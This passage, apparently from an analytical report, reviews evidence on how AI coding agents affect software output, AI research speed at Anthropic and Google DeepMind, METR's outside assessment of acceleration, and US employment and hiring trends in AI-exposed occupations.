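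The increases are also averages of each developer's own percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 50 to 100. For agents working alongside the developer, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. The second figure is probably closer to the effect on full-time programmers. Some of the rise may reflect people adopting tools just before a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

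Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to publish. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and human work at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the model's estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work at later stages. If AI doubles the amount of code, output rises by 43% at the next stage, 25% at the one after that and 17% at the third. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Developers could partly escape this limit by using the time they save to review code, but the formula doesn't allow for this.

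Evidence from inside companies also suggests that code review limits how much software work gets finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no statistically significant effect on the number of work items completed, and the data rule out an increase in completed items of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. If a team can review ten changes a week and agents raise the number it receives from eight to twelve, the backlog grows by two changes a week.

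Software output can rise without people using more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that about 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them. The figures leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

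Agents can already do more of the later stages than autocomplete could, so Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if AI takes over more of the reviewing. For now, the gap complicates comparisons between occupations, because a resolved complaint is close to a support centre's final product, while a commit is an early step towards a program. Software's lead over customer support could therefore be much smaller in finished work than in the tasks that most trials measure.

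## Evidence from inside AI companies

Clerks at an ordinary company may use AI less than programmers do because it is less useful for their work, or because their employer never gave them a good tool. Unequal access is a much less likely explanation inside an AI company, where lawyers and recruiters can use the same new models as engineers, with few limits. If engineers there still hand over more of their work to AI than lawyers do, the difference probably has something to do with the work itself.

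AI companies are also unusual in that they build models partly to help with their own research, and many of their staff are enthusiastic about AI. They are growing so fast that a job can change a great deal without anyone losing it. They also sell the tools whose benefits they describe, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published figures on AI's contribution to its code days after filing to go public. But they may also have a reason to play down the effect, since evidence that AI is speeding up AI research strengthens the case for regulating them.

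### Comparing roles at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary on the forum PyTorchKR (2026). If researchers worked a fifth of all employee hours, the ratio for everyone else would be about 2.8 to 1. Agents would then be working more hours than employees outside research too, but by a much smaller margin than in research.

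Hours of agent work can't be converted into hours of human work. An agent might spend an hour on a task that would take a person ten minutes or a whole day. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that agents also spend more time waiting for people than working. The study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

How long agents wait is less clear. According to the PyTorchKR summary, agents wait for about 80% of session time. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of delays, which is a weaker claim. Wilmers and colleagues call the six hours "hours worked", so the figure probably excludes waiting. If the six hours did include waiting, and waiting took up 80% of them, agents would do only 1.2 hours of active work for each employee hour.

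Output per person rose in several kinds of job. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Output also rose in accounts payable, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). AI can therefore probably raise output in office jobs that many other employers have hardly begun to change.

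These measures can't be used to rank the roles, because a commit is much further from a finished product than a signed contract is. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. That rules out differences between people as the explanation, but not changes at the company. Claude was becoming more popular over the same period, so sales staff might have closed more deals even without AI.

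The evidence for engineers is somewhat stronger, because the study compared 192 who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and they and their colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have started just as they began a project that needed a lot of code.

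When people have equal access to AI, software and other office work seem to differ more in how much work people delegate to it than in whether they use it at all. OpenAI's records also suggest this, since they show AI output per worker growing faster among its researchers than among its lawyers. Researchers may still have an advantage even with equal access, because AI companies have put so much effort into making agents good at code.

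### Attention and junior hiring

Anthropic's employees increasingly have to manage AI agents instead of doing the work themselves. Checking agents, building tools to monitor them and similar work take 22% of their time, up from 10%. Even non-technical employees would need half the week to read everything their agents write. An agent that reviews a contract in two minutes saves a lawyer little time if the lawyer then has to read the whole contract, so checking time may limit legal work more than the AI's speed does.

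Juniors also fell from 27% of the company's technical hires to 9%, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%, while the company tripled in size, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The number of juniors may still have grown. It would have doubled if technical staff tripled too.

Wilmers and colleagues link the change to AI. Wallstreetcn reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI. A company might also hire fewer juniors simply because it can suddenly attract the most experienced people in its field. Researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, since it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level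 Hiring* (2026).

Some other employers describe a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study of Copilot, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they too are likely to be ahead of most employers.

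### Why AI can write most of the code without making research much faster

Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

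Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project took 100 days, and AI makes 75 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 7.5 days and the rest still takes 25, so the project takes 32.5 days and the speed-up is 3.1. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 25 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 4.

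| Share of work AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The fraction f is the share of all research time that AI takes over, which is different from the share of code that AI writes. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI took over 80% of that work, f would be 40%, and research could become at most 1.7 times as fast. Even 40% may be too high if AI writes the easy code and leaves people the difficult parts. The speedup on the automated work, s, also has to account for the time people spend giving instructions and checking the result, so it is well below the speedup in producing code alone.

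The formula assumes that a project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows that this can't be quite right at Anthropic. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and each project still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding would only have doubled the number of projects they finished, and so the amount of code they produced. Anthropic produced eight times as much code, so its staff must be using more per project, either because extra code is worth writing once it takes little effort or because they write a lot of code that they barely need.

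Kwa therefore uses economic models in which researchers can do more coding and less of other work when coding gets cheaper. In the simplest one, a researcher's output rises by M^β, where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold. The result hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work:

- If code is a fairly poor substitute, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Researchers then spend only 17% of their time coding, and their output rises 2.75-fold.
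- If code is a good substitute, coding needs to be only about five times as fast. Researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and their output rises 2.9-fold.

Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the increase in output is 2.3- to 2.7-fold. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, reduces the increase to 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone.

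This estimate measures how much more each researcher gets done, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make research about 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of research, each researcher would have to get 3.5 times as much done.

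Anthropic's staff give higher estimates. In March 2026, their median answer was that AI had raised their output fourfold. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a strict reading of that figure would mean that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. The post calls this very unlikely. Some of the extra output may be work that people would never have bothered to do by hand.

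METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR criticised the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast a company's models improve avoids relying on code counts or staff estimates. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to do this, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic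 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence is much weaker for less clearly defined work, such as deciding which research to pursue.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

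When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its earlier progress look too slow. For example, if the index seemed to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 but actually rose by 13.6, a recent rate of 19 points a year would be 1.4 times the earlier rate, not 1.9 times. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

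Outsiders also lack some of the most important data, the scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores from public models alone could reflect a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the growth rate. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe, and adding the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

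METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

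AI seems to be speeding up AI development mainly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What METR could not publish

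Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can at least partly check the reasoning behind the 1.9 figure, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

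There is some basis for that trust in METR. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just finding what it expected. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

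Anthropic's own public estimate was only slightly lower. In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

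The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's plausible values range from 1.3 to 3, so its estimate of 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2 and can't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

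### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One of its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

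About 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *AI 开始"自我改进"，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that a proposed change counted as fully autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and that only 11.9% did. The other 88.1% could include a change that an engineer largely rewrote and one for which the engineer sent three short messages, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

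Huxiu also reports that AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes by September. That is at least as high as Anthropic's share of AI-written code, though the companies may count differently. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research if one company can have AI write nearly all its code and see no acceleration while another seems to have doubled its pace.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark may not be the reversal it sounds like, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. If improvements get harder to find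 each year, a company needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra.

Progress may also have sped up after September, when DeepMind's published data end. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence of that, since the lab's faster releases could reflect a decision to launch smaller improvements more often. Anthropic may have benefited more from AI than DeepMind, but the two companies also use different indexes. The METR estimate that includes all developers' models is also closer to DeepMind's result. An outside assessment of DeepMind like the one at Anthropic would help show how much of the difference is real.

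### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. The growth in training compute hasn't accelerated, so algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. For total progress to double, progress in algorithms would have to triple if each source used to provide half of the total, or rise 2.5-fold if algorithms provided two thirds.

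Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which further raises the amount of labour needed to speed up progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic progress takes about a 6-fold gain in labour, and a threefold gain takes a 9-fold one. She puts the range at roughly 4-fold to 9-fold because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour as ideas get harder to find, so she guesses that the gain in labour is now about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is consistent with her guess, though self-reports have been unreliable before.

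These figures are much higher than Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa was estimating the effect of coding agents alone in the spring of 2026. Cotra also works backwards from a doubling that could really be a 1.4-fold increase, and small changes in her assumptions change her result a lot. For example, if AI also gets twice as much out of each hour of experimental computing, the required gain in labour falls from 6-fold to about 3-fold. This is realistic, since in TasteVal Claude Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than the human experts did.

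Even Kwa's lower figure would put AI research at Anthropic far ahead of most other work. A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done needs 60% less time for the same output, whereas American workers who use AI say it saves them about 5% of their hours. Much of that difference could come from Anthropic's researchers having better models and easier access to them, so it would be fairer to compare them with other Anthropic staff. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time AI saves the company's lawyers or accountants.

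## Employment and hiring in software and other exposed occupations

Employment does not necessarily fall in the occupations where automation is furthest along, as the invented economy showed. An occupation can also lose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

Suppose AI lets each worker produce A times as much. If wages stay the same and prices fall in step with costs, the price drops to 1/A of its old level. Customers then buy A^ε times as much, where ε, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly demand responds to price. Dividing that by output per worker gives the change in jobs:

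new employment / old employment = A^(ε−1)

With A = 1.5, employment falls 18% if ε is 0.5 and rises 22% if ε is 1.5. If ε is 1, employment stays the same however productive the workers become. For the developers in the invented economy, A was 1.67 and demand rose 80%, so ε was about 1.15.

The formula can overestimate employment. If employers keep the savings as profit, prices and sales don't change, and with A = 1.5 a third of the jobs disappear. An occupation's wages are also usually only part of a product's cost. If developers account for 40% of the cost and other costs per unit stay the same, making developers 1.5 times as productive cuts the price by only 13%. Even with ε = 1.5, developer employment then falls 17% instead of rising 22%.

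Nobody has a good estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software, but it is probably higher in the long run than in the short run, so employment could fall at first and recover later.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

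Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

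The study first appeared in August 2025 with a headline fall of 13%, which rose to 16% when the researchers added data up to September. Both figures came from a model that adjusts for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. The shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 by the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer.

The estimates that adjust for shocks to firms have become less convincing. When the researchers applied the sample rules from August 2025 to their current data, the fall in the most exposed group, which includes software developers, was about 5% and could be due to chance. The fall was about 12% in the next group, which includes lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers. This result is not evidence that software lost junior jobs first.

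The main result does not depend on software either. The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Version of the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All occupations | −19.3 |
| Without computer occupations | −19.0 |
| Without technology firms | −16.6 |
| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −17.4 |
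| Adjusted for remote work | −18.5 |
| Adjusted for the share of graduates | −5.9, could be zero |

Leaving out every computer occupation hardly changes the gap. The most exposed fifth also includes customer service representatives, accountants, receptionists and office clerks, and young workers in those jobs have evidently fallen behind too.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. In a smaller set of firms that the researchers could follow back to 2018, it halves the gap from 18 to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

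The gap comes from reduced hiring, as young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it for help. AI explains this pattern better than a general slump does, although automation with Claude is also concentrated in particular kinds of desk work.

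The decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, which is a problem for the AI explanation. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed jobs, peaking in mid-2020. That gain was gone two and a half years later, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the most exposed jobs have lost about 17 more points in the three and a half years since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction to the pandemic boom should have stopped once employment was back to normal. But the relative decline was at least as fast before ChatGPT as after it, so whatever started it may have continued for some time after ChatGPT's release.

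The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey figure could be zero. The two sources agree better in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The evidence for a decline in junior jobs is therefore stronger in the office industries that employ many programmers than in the economy as a whole. The researchers describe these patterns but don't claim that AI caused them.

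### A slowdown among coders of all ages

Crane and Soto studied coders of all ages using the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households. They chose coders because coders rank as highly exposed on the main measures. More than 98% of coder jobs are in roughly the most exposed fifth of employment, compared with 17% to 18% of other jobs, whether exposure is measured by the 2023 ratings or by use of Claude.

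The study counted an occupation as coding if O*NET rates programming as important enough in it. These occupations make up about 3.7% of US employment. Most of the workers in them are software developers, computer scientists and web developers, but they also include database administrators and some physicists.

Coder employment grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown about 1% a year since. Part of this slowdown could reflect a bad period for the industries that employ coders. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same proportion of each industry's workforce. For example, if a bank's other staff grew by 2% while its number of coders stayed the same, it would have about 2% fewer coders than the calculated number.

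By this measure, annual growth in coder employment has been about 3.2 percentage points lower since ChatGPT than before. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs lost to the economy, since many of the people who would have held these jobs will have found other work, and some may be using their coding skills under another job title.

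The researchers checked the method on older technologies, including cash machines. The number of US bank tellers stayed about level for decades after cash machines spread, partly because cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more. But tellers became a much smaller share of bank staff. The method correctly detected that a technology can replace a lot of an occupation's work without reducing its total employment.

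The result is less certain than the 500,000 suggests:

- **Timing:** the gap widens clearly only from the middle of 2024. Employers may have needed time to react, but a statistical test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test is confusing AI with the end of the pandemic.
- **Definition of a coder:** when they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.
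- **Earlier decline:** coders were already falling behind their industries by about 1% a year before ChatGPT.
- **Expectations:** companies may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, so slower growth doesn't prove that it does the work now.

As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the analysis for the occupations least exposed to AI and, in most versions, found no similar slowdown. They did not repeat it for accountants or office clerks, so the study is evidence that coders experienced a slowdown, but not that they experienced it before workers in other exposed occupations.

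### Unemployment and job adverts

Workers who lose their jobs to AI should show up as unemployed, at least for a while. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, which counts automated use of Claude at work, with the 30% who have none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's rate relative to the other group's, so it would have detected a doubling from 3% to 6%. Unemployment also doubled in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

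These results date from March 2026. In July, McCrory still saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI, according to Fortune (2026). His employer's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that runs until May 2030.

Slower hiring can reduce employment without causing much unemployment. Suppose a tenth of a company's developers leave each year and it replaces only half of them. Its development staff shrinks by 5% a year, although nobody is laid off. The people it would have hired may take other work or stay in education. New graduates who can't find a job often have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

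Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, their rate of entry into the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, relative to occupations with no exposure. The result is barely statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. Workers over 25 showed no fall. This pattern agrees with the payroll records but isn't fully independent support, because a general freeze in office hiring would produce both results.

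Job adverts suggest a wider change than a loss of junior posts. Wang and colleagues found that employers were advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs and changing the tasks in others. Adverts for senior jobs changed earlier than those for junior jobs, and about 71% of the change in senior adverts came from which jobs employers advertised. For junior jobs, employers changed both which jobs they advertised and the tasks within them.

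Employers seem to have moved away from some exposed senior jobs too, even though older workers' employment held up in the payroll data. The two sources can differ because adverts cover only openings and may not lead to hires, while payrolls include everyone already in the job. Changes in the mix of occupations account for about 90% of the part of the decline that the researchers could link to visible features of the jobs, but this doesn't show which occupation changed first.

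### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates can hurt software companies that rely on investors to fund years of growth before they make a profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates makes little difference, and that the gap for young workers kept growing after rates stabilised and then fell. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss part of what happened to software.

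Technology companies also hired very quickly during the pandemic. In industries that employ many coders, total employment grew 4.7% a year from February 2020 to October 2022 and has shrunk about 1% a year since. Crane and Soto found that, over the whole period after 2020, these industries grew about as much as their earlier growth would suggest. The recent weakness therefore looks a lot like a return to trend. Openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, before AI agents could do much programming, and were mostly flat from 2024.

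Over-hiring less easily explains why coders fell behind other workers in the same industries. It could still explain this if companies had hired too many coders in particular, because Crane and Soto assume that an ordinary slump affects all of an industry's occupations equally. It is a poor explanation for the gap among young workers outside technology firms.

Sending simple work abroad could reduce junior hiring in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested a related idea by looking at jobs that people cannot do remotely, which are harder to move. Young workers in the more AI-exposed of these jobs, such as bank tellers and receptionists, also fell behind. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and found that remote work explained much of the apparent link between AI and the fall in junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll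 records, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not, so the result seems to depend heavily on the choice of data.

A 2022 tax change may have added to the slump. It required US companies to deduct research costs, including the salaries of many software developers, over several years instead of immediately. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether this reduced research spending. Coders also fell behind in industries that employ relatively few of them, where the change should have mattered less.

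Higher interest rates and over-hiring are probably the main reasons for the collapse in developer openings before 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, since the gaps kept growing as models improved and the earlier shocks faded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the relative employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell most in states where people use Claude most, although those states may have more technology companies. It is still unknown how much of the later decline AI explains.

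### Whether AI will replace software engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that software is a good test of whether capable AI leads to mass layoffs, because AI's abilities are most advanced there, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations slowed its adoption. They think that if mass layoffs haven't happened even in software, most other professions are safer still.

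Companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs are disputed. Block, a payments company, credited AI when it announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

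New York State asks companies to say in their layoff notices whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, only one company had said that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI's role, so 46 is probably too low. But when executives blame AI in talking to investors and don't mention it on an official form, there is little reason to trust either account.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect engineers to keep their jobs. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that the team can answer for. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, but they think the other two parts will resist automation even as AI improves. Deciding what to build requires understanding users and the business. Delivering requires someone to be accountable, and society can choose, through law and professional norms, to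 have a human in that role. Once AI can make some decisions, they no longer give a company an advantage over its rivals, so people move on to harder ones.

Jobs could still fall if all of this is right. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI made that part instant and left everything else to people, the employment formula would give these results:

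| Time spent coding | Output per developer | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 times | −5% | +5% |
| 61% | 2.6 times | −38% | +60% |

The work that AI can't do limits how productive each developer becomes, but whether employers need more or fewer developers depends on demand for software. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that this demand responds strongly to price, and they point out that the United States went from almost no programmers in 1950 to millions today. However, computers also became much cheaper and more common over that period, so demand for programmers would have grown even if each had produced no more than before. The number of new iPhone apps doubled without any rise in their use, which suggests that at least some kinds of extra software find few customers.

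Keeping engineers accountable for software doesn't determine how many are needed, because one engineer could answer for software that used to take five people to build. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. But a crane operator moves loads that once took many labourers, so the comparison is also consistent with far fewer people per project.

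Their evidence is good on what has happened so far. Companies haven't replaced their software engineers, and coder employment was still growing in the Federal Reserve study. They also accept that study's finding of slower growth and agree that AI affects jobs more through hiring than through layoffs. Their confidence about the future is harder to justify, because it depends on how much more software people will want and on whether AI stays too unreliable to check and deliver its own work.

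The distinction between writing code and the rest of the job may already matter for employment within software. US statistics separate computer programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design, from software engineers, who do more of the work of deciding what to build and delivering it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that programmer employment has been shrinking since well before AI, while engineering employment has grown. A decline among programmers is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect unless it has sped up.

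### Customer service, other exposed jobs and 58 companies

Customer service and software both rank near the top in observed exposure, and employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in both since ChatGPT was released. Higher productivity should affect the two differently. A company may well want more software when it becomes cheaper to produce, but it won't want more complaints just because they are cheaper to answer. Customer service could therefore lose a larger share of its jobs even if AI has taken over less of its work.

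According to ZURB, a design company, a report by the investment firm SignalFire found that total hiring at big technology companies was 25% below its 2019 level, but hiring of engineers was down only 11%. At the 12 largest, engineers rose from 46% of new hires in 2019 to 55% in 2025. These companies build software, so they may be more reluctant to do without engineers than other staff. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is displacing engineers before their colleagues in sales or recruiting. They don't contradict the Federal Reserve study, which measures employment of coders across the whole economy rather than hiring at technology companies.

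Pay data do not clearly show a collapse in demand for young developers. After ChatGPT's release, their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although the gap later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid engineers, which would increase average pay even if nobody got a raise.

Anthropic's interviews with companies that use Claude offer some evidence of how employers make staffing decisions. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the researchers chose the 58 companies, which ranged from start-ups and law firms to trucking companies, for variety rather than to represent the economy. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated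 the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

Several of the affected jobs are outside software. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it assigned the checking to an agent. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question by writing and defending such queries, so a company that does without them now may later lack experienced analysts.

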